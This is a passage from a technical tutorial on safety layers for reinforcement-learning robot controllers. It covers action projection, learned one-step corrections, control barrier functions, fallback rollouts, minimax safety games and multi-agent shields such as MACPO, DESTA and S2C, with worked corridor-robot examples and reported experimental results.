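After accelerating at +2, the robot would still be almost a metre from the wall but could no longer avoid hitting it. With an acceleration of 0, it would have exactly enough distance left to stop. Only accelerations from −2 to 0 pass the check, so the layer replaces +2 with 0, the nearest permitted action. At the next step, only full braking passes. If the policy keeps proposing +2, the layer brakes at −2 until the robot stops just at the wall, though a real layer would add a safety margin.

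Krasowski and colleagues use the term *action projection* for choosing the nearest permitted action. In *action replacement*, the layer instead substitutes an action that need not resemble the proposed one, such as full braking or a random choice from the permitted range. With *action masking*, the policy can choose only from the permitted range, here from −2 to 0. All three methods kept the robot safe in the researchers' tests on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor. Replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms, even though it is comparatively simple to build.

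### A one-step correction learned from data

In the corridor, the engineer has a formula for the stopping distance. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed a layer for cases where no such formula is available but records of past behaviour are. It monitors a measurable quantity $\bar c(s)$, such as a temperature or the closeness of a wall, that must stay below a limit $c_{\max}$. From the records, a small neural network learns how strongly each part of the action affects that quantity over one step:

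$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + m(s)^\top a.$$

The network takes the state and outputs the vector $m(s)$. The prediction can depend on the state in complicated ways, but for any given state it is linear in the action, which makes the correction easy to calculate. The layer looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal $a_{\text{task}}$ that keeps the prediction within the limit:

$$\min_a\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - a_{\text{task}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar c(s) + m(s)^\top a \le c_{\max}.$$

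If the proposal already meets the limit, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the nearest permitted action lies exactly on the limit, and the shortest way there is straight against $m(s)$. The solution is therefore $a^* = a_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, m(s)$ for some $\lambda$. Substituting this into the limit gives

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{m(s)^\top a_{\text{task}} + \bar c(s) - c_{\max}}{m(s)^\top m(s)}\right\}.$$

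Suppose a policy directly sets the speed of a robot that is 20 centimetres from a wall and must stay at least 10 centimetres away. Let $\bar c$ be minus the distance in metres, so $\bar c = -0.2$ and $c_{\max} = -0.1$. In a tenth of a second, each metre per second of speed towards the wall brings the robot 0.1 metres closer, so $m = 0.1$. If the policy proposes 2 m/s, then $\lambda = (0.2 - 0.2 + 0.1)/0.01 = 10$ and the corrected speed is $2 - 10 \times 0.1 = 1$ m/s, which leaves the robot exactly 10 centimetres from the wall. If the robot can also move sideways, the correction reduces only its speed towards the wall.

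With several limits, the layer calculates $\lambda$ for each and applies only the correction with the largest $\lambda$. The result is exact only if at most one limit affects the solution. Dalal and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable when a robot avoids obstacles, because usually only one obstacle is closest, and they saw no problems near corners. They suggest combining limits that interact, for example by monitoring the smaller of two distances.

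The correction needs only a few multiplications and a maximum, and it works with any algorithm with continuous actions. But the layer checks only one step ahead, so it can detect danger too late for the robot to brake. Suppose the corridor robot is 25 centimetres from the wall and approaching it at 2 m/s, again with a required clearance of 10 centimetres. Even with a perfect prediction of the next distance, the layer would have to command a deceleration of 10 m/s², five times what the brakes can deliver.

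The linear model also has no term for motion that continues without action. When the acceleration is 0, it predicts that the distance will not change, but a robot coasting at 2 m/s comes 20 centimetres closer to the wall in a tenth of a second. More training cannot fix this because the model multiplies the network's output by the action. The model suits robots whose policy sets their speed directly. For a robot controlled by force or acceleration, the engineer needs a wide safety margin or a better model.

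### The experiments of 2018

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the policy set the velocity of a ball that had to follow a target, which jumped to a new place every two seconds on a line or inside a cube. In the other two, the policy fired a spaceship's engines to reach a target, either between two parallel walls or inside a diamond-shaped arena. A run ended when the ball left its region or the spaceship's bow touched a wall. To allow for inertia, the layer started correcting at a distance from the boundary, which was a tenth of the region's width for the ball and a twentieth of the corridor's width for the spaceship.

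For each task, the researchers first collected 1,000 runs of random actions and trained the model on them. A network with ten hidden neurons was enough. When they used one random action throughout each run instead of choosing a new one at every step, the model predicted more accurately but the safety layer worked less well. They concluded that the variety of the data mattered more than the prediction error.

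They trained the policies with DDPG, an older off-policy algorithm whose network outputs a single action instead of a distribution. For comparison, they trained other policies with a penalty for coming near the boundary. The penalty was 1 point for the ball and 1,000 for the spaceship, the same scale as the task reward. They tried six widths for the penalised zone, from 0.08 to 0.23, with ten repetitions each. After each training run, they did a test run and recorded whether it ended in a violation.

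With the penalty, a significant share of the test runs ended in violations at every width. The best width varied between tasks with no clear pattern. With the safety layer, there were no violations in any of the ten repetitions on any task. The layer also made learning faster. Without it, the spaceship kept hitting the walls and starting again before it reached the target. Only the policies with the layer learned the spaceship tasks, and the penalty made the spaceship's results worse.

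These results made a strong case for correcting actions at a time when few learned controllers had a safety layer, but they are not a hard guarantee of safety. The 1,000 runs used to collect the model's data could also end in violations, so the protection began only after data collection. On a real machine, Dalal and colleagues would set a cautious limit during data collection and have a conventional controller take over when the machine reached it. The comparison also varied only the width of the penalised zone, not the size of the penalty, so a larger penalty might have done better. Krasowski and colleagues later classed the method as one with probabilistic guarantees, meaning that it may occasionally miss unsafe actions.

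Later designs looked further ahead. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, replaced the one-step model with a *safety critic*, which estimates the chance that an action will lead to failure at any later time. Like the other critics in SAC, it moves towards a target, here

$$y_{\text{fail}} = I(s) + \big(1 - I(s)\big)\,\gamma\, Q_{\text{fail}}(s',a'),$$

where $I(s)$ is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. The policy may then draw only actions whose estimated risk is below a threshold. As with a discounted budget, the estimate is lower than the true probability, so the threshold must be well below the risk the engineer would accept.

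The safety critic learns from failures, so Srinivasan and colleagues first trained it where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator, and then used it to restrict learning on a new task. They found that data from unrestricted early policies could make the critic too pessimistic, because it would rate a careful action as dangerous if a reckless one followed. They therefore trained the critic on runs in which it was already blocking risky actions.

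### A barrier function and a quadratic program

A *control barrier function* $h(s)$ is positive inside a safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The layer limits how fast $h$ may fall. If $\dot h$ is its rate of change and $k$ a positive number that the engineer chooses, every action must satisfy

$$\dot h(s,a) \ge -k\,h(s).$$

The condition allows $h$ to fall quickly far inside the set, where $h$ is large, but only slowly near the edge and not at all on the edge. It implies that $h$ at time $t$ is at least $h(0)\,e^{-kt}$, which is always positive if the robot starts inside the set.

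The corridor robot needs an $h$ that includes its speed. If $h$ were the distance alone, its rate of change would be $-v$, which the acceleration cannot alter at that instant, and the layer would have nothing to adjust. The distance left over after stopping works:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{4}, \qquad \dot h = -v - \frac{v}{2}\,a,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed towards it and $a$ the acceleration. The condition $\dot h \ge -kh$ then becomes an upper limit on the acceleration:

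$$a \le \frac{2kh}{v} - 2.$$

On the edge of the set, where $h = 0$, the limit is −2 and the robot must brake fully. At 1.2 metres and 2 m/s, $h$ is 0.2. The choice of $k$ decides how early and how gently the layer acts:

| $k$ (per second) | Highest acceleration allowed at 1.2 m | Distance at which the layer starts to reduce a proposed +2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.8 m/s² | 5 m |
| 5 | −1.0 m/s² | 1.8 m |
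| 10 | 0 m/s² | 1.4 m |

The distances in the last column are for a speed of 2 m/s. With $k = 10$, the layer makes the same correction as the exact check. Smaller values start the correction earlier and make it smoother, but they slow the robot when it is in no danger. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, turn a safe set that the engineer already has into a barrier function, with one parameter that sets how strongly the layer intervenes. They describe being able to adjust this as the main advantage over layers that act only at the edge of a set.

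For a robot with many motors, the layer finds the correction with a *quadratic program*, a standard kind of optimisation that computers solve quickly:

$$\min_{a}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - a_{\text{task}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(s,a) \ge -k\,h(s) \;\text{ and the motor limits.}$$

This requires the action to affect $\dot h$ linearly, as force and acceleration do in many robot models. With one barrier function and no motor limits, the program has a closed-form solution. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses this solution to correct actions in 4,096 parallel simulations without running an optimiser. The formula has the same form as the one by Dalal and colleagues, but the effect of each action is calculated from a known $h$ instead of learned from records. The barrier condition also lets the correction begin well before the robot reaches the limit.

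The formula assumes continuous control, but the robot decides only ten times a second. Suppose the robot is 1.41 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s, and $k = 10$. The condition allows accelerations up to 2.1 m/s², so the safety layer approves an acceleration of 2 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the robot is 1.20 m from the wall but needs 1.21 m to stop. Hsu and colleagues therefore require $k$ to be less than one divided by the time step, here 10, and note that engineers usually add a small margin. Alternatively, the safety layer can check the predicted next state $s'$ directly, with the condition $h(s') \ge \rho\, h(s)$ for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1.

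A disturbance can push a robot out of the set of states that the safety layer was designed to keep it in. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the robot still stays inside a somewhat larger set. The engineer therefore has to leave enough room between the edge of the designed set and the nearest state in which the robot would fail.

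Finding $h$ is the hardest part. Hsu and colleagues report that existing methods tend to work only for restricted kinds of system and become impractical for complicated robots. A poorly chosen $h$ may also require more than the motors can deliver. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that conflicting safety and motor limits can leave the program without a solution. In the corridor, this conflict cannot occur inside the set because $h$ already accounts for the strength of the brakes.

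### A fallback policy in reserve

Another design adds a *fallback policy*, a controller designed only to keep the robot safe. The safety layer checks each proposed action. If the action passes, the layer sends it to the motors unchanged. Otherwise, it sends the fallback's action instead. In the corridor, the fallback is full braking.

One way to make the check is with a *safety value*, the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on and the disturbances are as bad as they can be. Let $g(s)$ be the margin in the present state, negative in the failure set, and let $e$ be a disturbance. Then

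$$V_{\text{safe}}(s) = \min\Big\{\, g(s),\; \max_a \min_e V_{\text{safe}}(s') \Big\}.$$

The layer accepts an action if the safety value of the next state is at least zero for every disturbance. In the corridor, with the distance as the margin, the safety value of an approaching robot is $d - v^2/4$, the same as the barrier function. Hsu and colleagues show more generally that a safety value is a valid barrier function wherever it is smooth, so an engineer can calculate the value first and then use it in a quadratic program.

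That calculation usually starts from the failure set and works backwards over a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, it needs 10,000 points for the corridor robot's distance and speed, but a trillion for a robot with six variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables.

For larger robots, a neural network can approximate the value. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) train one with SAC in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*. The reward is positive while the robot stays out of the failure set, and the penalty for entering it grows with time to cancel the effect of discounting. States from which failure is unavoidable should therefore have negative values. With perfect training, the layer would be safe with a threshold of zero. An imperfect network has no such guarantee, so the engineer has to raise the threshold until the layer works in tests.

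Instead of a value, the layer can use a simulation at every step, known as a rollout:

1. Simulate the proposed action for one step.
2. From there, simulate the fallback until the robot reaches a state that is known to be safe, such as standing still clear of the wall.
3. If the robot gets there within a set time without touching the failure set, send the proposed action to the motors. Otherwise, send the fallback's action.

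At 1.2 metres and 2 m/s, the layer simulates one step of acceleration and then braking from 2.2 m/s, which would take eleven more steps. The simulated robot hits the wall, so the layer rejects +2 and brakes at −2. Braking is sure to work because the layer approved the previous action only after simulating braking from the present state and finding that it succeeded. If disturbances are possible, the layer simulates the whole range of states they could cause and approves an action only if the robot stays clear of the wall in all of them.

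*Applied Safety Critical Control* shows that a layer can enforce safety using only the information from such a finite simulation, so the engineer needs no formula for the safe set. But a poor fallback makes the set small. If the fallback used only half the braking force, a layer on a robot moving at 2 m/s would start to reject +2 at about 2.6 metres from the wall instead of 1.4, although the robot could still stop safely with its full brakes.

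A switch also moves the robot less smoothly than a projection does. If the policy keeps proposing +2 from 1.2 metres, the switch brakes fully for six steps, allows one step of acceleration when the robot has slowed to 0.8 m/s, and then brakes again. Hsu and colleagues call this chatter. One remedy is to plan a whole safe path at each step, choosing the path whose first action is closest to the proposal, but this takes far more computation.

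The rollout can handle the box hidden behind a corner. Hsu and colleagues describe a layer that allows an action only if the robot could still brake to a stop afterward within the space its sensors have found to be free. The space behind the corner is unknown, so the layer slows the robot before it gets there, without anyone having to set a speed limit for that corner. Their proof covers obstacles that do not move.

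Hsu and colleagues argue that every safety filter with a guarantee depends on a fallback, even if the layer never uses it. The layer only has to preserve the option. This helps to compare the designs:

| Design | Needed beforehand | Computed at each step | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned one-step model | Records of varied actions | A closed-form correction | None |
| Barrier function | A valid $h$ and a model of how actions change it | A quadratic program | The action that raises $h$ fastest |
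| Safety value | The value, calculated or learned | The value after the proposed action | The action with the highest value |
| Rollout | A simulator, a fallback and a small safe set | A simulation of several steps | Designed by hand or trained |

The first design has no fallback because Dalal and colleagues assume that a suitable correction exists. The three-step proof therefore does not apply to it.

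### A penalty, a budget and a layer on the same task

A safety layer can correct an action before the robot moves, while a penalty or a budget changes the policy only after violations in training. If the layer's assumptions hold, it guarantees that no run will contain a violation. A budget guarantees at most a limit on average cost, and a fixed penalty doesn't specify a limit.

Sue and colleagues compared all three on a simulated car that had to reach a goal on the far side of a forbidden circle, where the shortest route led through the circle. The table gives averages over ten repetitions, with 100 test runs to measure safety:

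| Method | Reward | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Large penalty | −2.1 | 100% |
| Budget with a Lagrange multiplier | 2.8 | 100% |
| Learned safety layer | 7.1 | 100% |

The penalty and the budget were as safe as the layer in these tests, so the layer's advantage was higher reward. That advantage is uncertain because results varied considerably between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 8.5 for the penalty and 3.4 for the layer. Sue and colleagues also searched for a good value for the layer's threshold, much as engineers search for a penalty weight.

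The layer was particularly useful for policies that had not been trained with it. With the layer, a policy that chose its actions at random had no violations, and neither did policies trained with DDPG or one of its successors. A penalty or a budget could have helped these policies only if they were retrained. However, a policy trained with PPO broke the limits in 1.2% of its runs. Sue and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the safety policy, which they trained with SAC and which sampled its corrections from a distribution. If the safe set had been exact and the correction deterministic, the choice of task policy could not have affected whether the limits were broken.

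## Safety when other agents move

Unlike a wall, a person or a second robot moves and may respond to the robot's own movements, so the same action can be safe with one partner and cause a collision with another. This makes it harder to rely on training alone, because engineers can seldom train a robot with every person and robot it will meet. It also makes a safety layer harder to build, because the designer has to make an assumption about what the others might do.

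### A budget holds for the partners in training

Suppose the corridor robot trains with partners that give way in 99 encounters out of 100, and collides in half of the encounters in which they don't. It averages 0.005 collisions per encounter, which meets a budget of 0.01. Among partners that give way only half the time, the same policy averages 0.25 collisions per encounter, 25 times the budget. A penalty weight that worked with the first partners gives no more protection with the second. Wu and colleagues object to cost budgets because the opponent's strategy affects which situations the robot meets, so a policy can satisfy its budget in training and exceed it against a new opponent. A wet floor has a similar effect, but people can also adapt to the robot's behavior. If they find that it always stops for them, they may cut in front of it more often.

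Theory offers little assurance about new partners. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, extend the cost budget to a *constrained Markov game*, in which each agent has its own limits on expected cost. They derive a bound on how far an agent's expected cost $C^i$ can rise when the agents' policies change. If only one partner changes, the bound becomes

$$C^i_{\text{new}} \;\le\; C^i_{\text{old}} + \frac{4\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D,$$

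where $A_{\max}$ is the largest cost advantage of any action, ignoring its sign, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new partner's choices in the state where they differ most. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction is 39,600 times $A_{\max}$. Even a tiny difference of $D = 0.001$ lets the cost rise by about 40 times $A_{\max}$. The real rise may be far smaller, but the bound says nothing useful about a stranger.

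Gu and colleagues use the bound to train a team together. Their algorithm, MACPO, updates the agents one at a time in random order, and each agent leaves room in its limit for the changes that earlier agents have made. In its ideal form, a team that starts within its limits stays within them, and no update lowers the shared reward. The practical version uses approximations, so it can exceed a limit and must then make an update that only reduces unsafe behavior. In simulations where separate agents controlled different parts of one robot, MACPO kept unsafe behavior at or near zero. HAPPO, an algorithm that ignores the safety limits, exceeded them but earned at least as much reward on every task. Gu and colleagues call MACPO's constraints "hard", but they limit only averages and cover only agents that trained together.

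### Safety as a game against the worst opponent

A safety layer does not need a forecast of the partner's usual behaviour if it accounts for everything the partner could do. Safety then becomes a zero-sum Markov game. The controller chooses the robot's action $a$, and an opponent chooses $e$, which now covers the other agent's movement as well as disturbances such as wheel slip. The controller's payoff is the smallest safety margin during the run, and the opponent's is its negative. Finishing the task does not add to either payoff.

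The game's value satisfies the *minimax safety Bellman equation*, which the fallback layer already used for disturbances. The value is the smaller of the present margin $g(s)$ and the future value $\max_a \min_e V_{\text{safe}}(s')$. An ordinary Bellman equation adds the present reward to the discounted future value, so high rewards later can make up for a low reward now. Taking the smaller of the two prevents this. For example, a run with margins of 1.0, 0.6, −0.1 and 0.8 metres has a larger sum than a run with a margin of 0.2 metres at all four steps, 2.3 against 0.8. The safety game still ranks the first run below the second, because its smallest margin is −0.1 metres, which means a collision.

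The order of the maximum and minimum gives the opponent an advantage, because it picks $e$ after seeing $a$. Suppose the robot can dodge left or right and an attacker can lunge left or right. If they pick the same side, they collide and the margin is −0.1. Otherwise it is 0.2. When both choose at random at the same moment, the average margin is 0.05, which is positive even though they collide in half of the runs. When the attacker sees the dodge first, the value is −0.1, which correctly indicates that the robot cannot guarantee its safety from that position.

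The corridor shows how much more room a moving agent requires. Someone can always walk into a robot that has stopped, so no layer can promise that there will be no contact at all. The engineer can require instead that the robot has stopped before any contact. Let $d$ be the gap and $w$ the other agent's highest speed towards the robot. Braking takes $v/a$ seconds, with $a$ the strength of full braking, and the other agent covers up to $wv/a$ metres in that time. The robot therefore needs

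$$d \;\ge\; \frac{v^2}{2a} + \frac{wv}{a}.$$

A robot moving at 2 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 1 metre to stop before hitting a wall. It needs 2.5 metres if a person is walking towards it at 1.5 m/s, because the person covers 1.5 metres in the second the robot takes to stop.

### Training the opponent with soft actor-critic

A four-legged robot has too many variables for a calculation like this, but it can learn the safety game in simulation. ISAACS, a method that Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac published in 2023, adapts soft actor-critic for this purpose by training a controller and a disturbance policy against each other. A safety critic $Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a,e)$ judges both actions together. In the version that Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, use, the critic moves towards the target

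$$y_{\text{safe}} = (1-\gamma)\,g(s') + \gamma \min\Big\{ g(s'),\; \bar Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a',e') \Big\}.$$

The controller is trained to raise the critic's estimate and the disturbance policy to lower it, each with an entropy bonus as in ordinary SAC. Suppose the next margin is 0.5 metres and the critic's estimate for what follows is −0.2. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is $0.005 - 0.198 = -0.193$. If the estimate were 0.8, the target would be 0.5, because a safer future cannot increase the next state's margin.

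The discount makes distant failures look harmless here too. In an extreme case, a robot that cannot avoid failure keeps a margin of 1 metre until the margin drops to −0.1 at the failure. With $\gamma = 0.99$, states more than about ten steps before the failure have positive values and count as safe. With $\gamma = 0.999$, only states more than about 95 steps before it do. The discounted equation approaches the exact one as $\gamma$ approaches one.

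Training two opposed policies can also cycle, with the disturbance finding a weakness and the controller fixing it in a way that creates another. ISAACS updates its networks in turn, each with its own gradient. MAGICS makes the disturbance learn faster than the controller, so the controller always faces something close to the worst response to its current policy. When it updates the critic, it also accounts for how both policies will react to the change. Wang and colleagues prove that training then converges to a local minimax equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. This guarantee has a serious limitation, because at a local equilibrium the learned disturbance need only be the worst among similar ones, and a different kind of attack may still succeed.

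Wang and colleagues trained controllers with two methods, MAGICS and ISAACS, using simulated pulls of up to 50 newtons, then had a person tug at a real four-legged robot. With MAGICS, the robot stayed up for the whole 25-second test, including a peak above 120 newtons. With ISAACS, it failed at a peak below 120 newtons. But the person did not apply identical forces in the two cases, and the gain was smaller on a simulated pendulum. There, the MAGICS controller won 66.5% of games against the disturbance that MAGICS had learned, and a plain adversarial version of SAC won 61.25% against the same disturbance.

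Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, use a safety value learned this way as a barrier function, and prove that the exact value protects the largest set that the robot can defend against every allowed disturbance. Their layer looks for the action closest to the task policy's proposal that satisfies

$$\min_e Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a,e) \;\ge\; \rho\, V_{\text{safe}}(s), \qquad 0 < \rho \le 1.$$

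If the present value is 0.2 and $\rho = 0.9$, every possible reply must leave a value of at least 0.18. The critic can be trained in a simulator, so the layer needs no equations for the robot's movement. A network predicts the worst $e$, so the layer doesn't have to search for it at every step. Oh and colleagues trained this network against many different controllers, because a network trained only against the safety controller may not find the worst $e$ for other actions.

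In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, with pushes of up to 50 newtons anywhere on its torso, the layer kept the robot safe in all 50 trials. A layer that switched to a fallback at the last moment kept it safe in 38% of trials, and the task policy alone did so in 16%. The last-moment layer also switched between policies so often that the robot made little progress. Fifty trials are too few to rule out occasional failures, since a layer that failed in 5% of runs would still have an 8% chance of passing all 50. When the disturbance is learned, the proof covers only disturbance policies close to the learned one.

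### Robots that share a layer

Planning for the worst case wastes space when the other agent belongs to the same fleet. Suppose two corridor robots approach each other at 2 m/s. If each allows for the other to keep coming, each needs a gap of 3 metres. If both are certain to brake, a gap of 2 metres is enough for the pair. But the safety of one robot's action then depends on what the other does. The table shows this for robots that start 2.45 metres apart:

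| Acceleration of A | Acceleration of B | Gap after 0.1 s | Gap needed for both to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.05 m | 2.00 m |
| +2 | −2 | 2.05 m | 2.02 m |
| +2 | 0 | 2.04 m | 2.21 m |
| +2 | +2 | 2.03 m | 2.42 m |

Robot A can safely accelerate if robot B brakes, but not if B keeps its speed. A check on A's action alone therefore can't establish whether the action is safe, unless it assumes worst-case behavior from B. Gu and colleagues give the example of two cars entering an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other.

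The obvious solution is a central layer that receives every robot's proposal and corrects them together. Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, built an early one by extending the learned one-step model of Dalal and colleagues. That layer had a closed-form correction because it assumed that only one limit mattered at a time. The assumption fails with several robots, because when A is too close to B, B is also too close to A. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues therefore solve a quadratic program:

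$$\min_{a,\varepsilon}\; \lVert a - a_{\text{task}}\rVert^2 + \kappa \sum_j \varepsilon_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar c_j(s) + m_j(s)^\top a \le c_{\max,j} + \varepsilon_j, \quad \varepsilon_j \ge 0.$$

Here $a$ contains the actions of all the robots. Each $\varepsilon_j$ is a *slack*, a variable that lets the layer break limit $j$ for a penalty of $\kappa$ per unit. Robots with limited acceleration may have no joint action that meets every limit, and without slack the program then has no solution. If $\kappa$ is larger than every Lagrange multiplier of the original problem, the layer uses slack only when no joint action meets every limit. This is an exact penalty like the one by Zhang and colleagues, but it applies to a single correction instead of a whole policy. Calculating the multipliers takes time, so Sheebaelhamd and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 1,000.

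They tested three simulated agents that had to reach separate targets without colliding. In normal conditions, neither the layer with slack nor the one without it allowed any collisions. The researchers then made the task harder, either by starting the agents in unsafe positions or by disturbing them after every step. The table gives average collisions over 8,000 training runs and then over 100 test runs:

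| Layer | Unsafe starts | Disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174,267 / 1,387 | 194,844 / 1,500 |
| Without slack | 27,210 / 137 | 112,190 / 678 |
| With slack | 3,977 / 53 | 3,899 / 41 |

Relaxing the strict limits with slack made the layer much safer. Without slack, the program had no solution in 20.9% of runs with unsafe starts and 56.7% of runs with disturbances. It had no fallback policy, so at those moments it could not correct the agents' proposals. With slack, it could still choose the joint action that came closest to meeting the limits.

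The layer with slack was not a hard constraint either, with about 40 to 50 collisions in 100 test runs. The training procedure also added random noise to the corrected actions, so the agents did not carry them out exactly. With unsafe starts, the average reward was lower with slack (−136) than for agents without a layer (−94). A central layer can only protect agents whose actions it can correct, which excludes pedestrians and other companies' robots.

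### A safety agent that chooses when to intervene

Markov games can also describe the relationship between a task policy and its own safety layer. In DESTA, from Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *DESTA*, the two players are a task agent and a safety agent that control the same machine. The safety agent sees the proposed action and decides whether to replace it with its own. The game is not zero-sum, because the task agent maximises reward while the safety agent maximises

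$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(-L_t - c_{\text{int}}\, I_t\Big)\right],$$

where $L_t$ is the cost of safety violations at step $t$, $I_t$ is 1 when the safety agent intervenes and 0 otherwise, and $c_{\text{int}}$ is a fixed price for intervening.

The penalty for intervening keeps the safety agent from taking over all the time, but it also means the agent will leave some avoidable risks in place. For example, if an action has a 5% chance of causing a violation with a 10-point penalty, an intervention that removes the risk saves an average of 0.5 points. If the penalty for intervening is 1 point, the safety agent does better to let the risk stand. DESTA therefore still requires choosing how heavily to penalize interventions relative to violations, even though the safety agent does not weigh safety against the task reward.

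DESTA, a method by Mguni and colleagues, uses three SAC policies: one for the task, one for safe actions and one that decides when to switch. The safe action is deterministic, which avoids random errors during a correction. In one test, the shortest path through a graph crossed a dangerous zone. DESTA found the shortest safe route sooner than SAC, CPO and versions of PPO with and without a Lagrange multiplier. It also made a previously trained, unsafe SAC policy safe, and the policy could still reach the goal. DESTA had the lowest safety costs in two simple simulations, a lunar lander and a grid of ice, but Mguni and colleagues did not test it on a robot. Their convergence proofs cover simpler learners than the three neural networks.

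### A touchdown game with a safety layer

The most direct test of a safety layer against moving opponents is Wu and colleagues' touchdown game, in which two four-legged robots each try to cross the other's end of a small field. Their method, Safety to Competence (S2C), first uses MAGICS to train a safety controller and critic without any task reward. It then turns them into a layer of the kind Oh and colleagues propose, which uses the fallback policy if a short search finds no safe action. The task policies are then trained in a simulator that includes this layer, and the finished robots keep it.

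S2C relies on a theorem about *exploitability*, the difference between what a policy could secure in the game and what it earns against the opponent best able to beat it. A policy with zero exploitability has no weakness that an opponent can use. For a lone robot, a perfect layer does not reduce reward. Wu and colleagues prove a two-player counterpart of this result. If both players have perfect layers, a Nash equilibrium of the game with the layers is also an equilibrium of the original game among safe policies.

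The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the players are at equilibrium with the layers in place, and one player could do better in the original game by switching to another safe policy. That player could propose the same actions with the layer in place and make the same gain, because a perfect layer leaves safe actions unchanged. But no player can gain by switching at an equilibrium, so no such policy exists.

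The theorem compares a player only with opponents that also restrict themselves to safe actions, so it doesn't cover a rival willing to crash. It also requires the game to start in a state from which each robot can stay safe whatever the other does. On such a small field, a rival of equal speed may be able to force contact from anywhere, in which case no starting state qualifies. The theorem also assumes perfect safety layers, and Wu and colleagues say that a guarantee for imperfect ones is still an open problem.

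They compared S2C with eight alternatives. Four were policies trained with early termination (ending a run at any violation), a reward penalty, CPO or PPO-Lagrangian. The other four were the same policies with S2C's layer added after training. Each method had five training repetitions and played 31,200 games in each version of the task. In the symmetric game both robots try to score, and in the asymmetric game one attacks and the other defends. Where a cell has two figures, the first is without the layer and the second with it:

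| Training method | Symmetric: games won | Symmetric: safe games | Asymmetric: games won | Asymmetric: safe games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Early termination | 56.0%, 51.3% | 84.2%, 87.6% | 68.1%, 46.0% | 69.7%, 69.1% |
| Penalty | 52.8%, 53.5% | 75.9%, 89.2% | 51.4%, 41.6% | 68.9%, 76.6% |
| CPO | 37.6%, 40.5% | 65.3%, 84.3% | 22.3%, 30.6% | 46.9%, 71.4% |
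| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2%, 44.6% | 69.1%, 91.5% | 63.0%, 49.5% | 67.6%, 75.7% |

S2C won the most games in both versions. In the symmetric game, adding the layer after training raised every policy's safe rate, by up to 22.4 percentage points, and changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. In the asymmetric game, it lowered the win rates of three of the four policies, including a 22.1-point drop for early termination. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies had not learned to work with the layer and kept proposing unsafe actions, so the layer often interrupted them.

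S2C's safe rate was about 90%, so the learned layer did not enforce a hard constraint. The robot may not have caused some of these failures, because a collision makes both robots' margins negative, and any negative margin counts as a safety violation. PPO-Lagrangian with the layer was slightly safer than S2C in the symmetric game but won far fewer games.

In the symmetric game, S2C's strongest opponent won 11 percentage points more games than it lost, while the other methods' strongest opponents had leads of 54 to 75 points. Wu and colleagues call this lead "empirical exploitability". It is a lower limit on the real figure because the opponents were the best versions of the nine methods, and none was trained specifically to beat S2C.

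They then had a real robot play the asymmetric game against a person. Each method played ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender. An attacker succeeded by scoring, and a defender by holding out until time ran out:

| Method | Attacking: success | Attacking: safe | Defending: success | Defending: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 70% | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Early termination | 50% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
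| Penalty | 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| CPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20% | 20% | 10% | 60% |

S2C did best even though it faced the person's highest average peak speeds, 2.14 m/s when it attacked and 2.40 m/s when it defended. It still had three safety violations in 20 rounds with a person on the field. CPO had no safety violations in defence, but only because the robot wandered across the field without contesting the person's path. S2C's lead over early termination was only one or two rounds out of ten in each role, which chance could easily explain. The trials also left out the four policies with an added layer, so they cannot separate the benefit of the layer from the benefit of training with it.

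### When the worst case makes a robot timid

An opponent in a touchdown game has a reason to behave almost as badly as the worst-case model allows. Most people in a corridor only want to get past. A layer built for the worst case is still valid among them, but it may slow the robot for attacks that never come. For the corridor robot, the stopping formula gives these top speeds towards a person:

| Distance to the person | Person assumed to stand still | Person may walk at 1.5 m/s | Person may run at 3 m/s |
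|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.4 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 1 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 2 m | 2.8 m/s | 1.7 m/s | 1.1 m/s |

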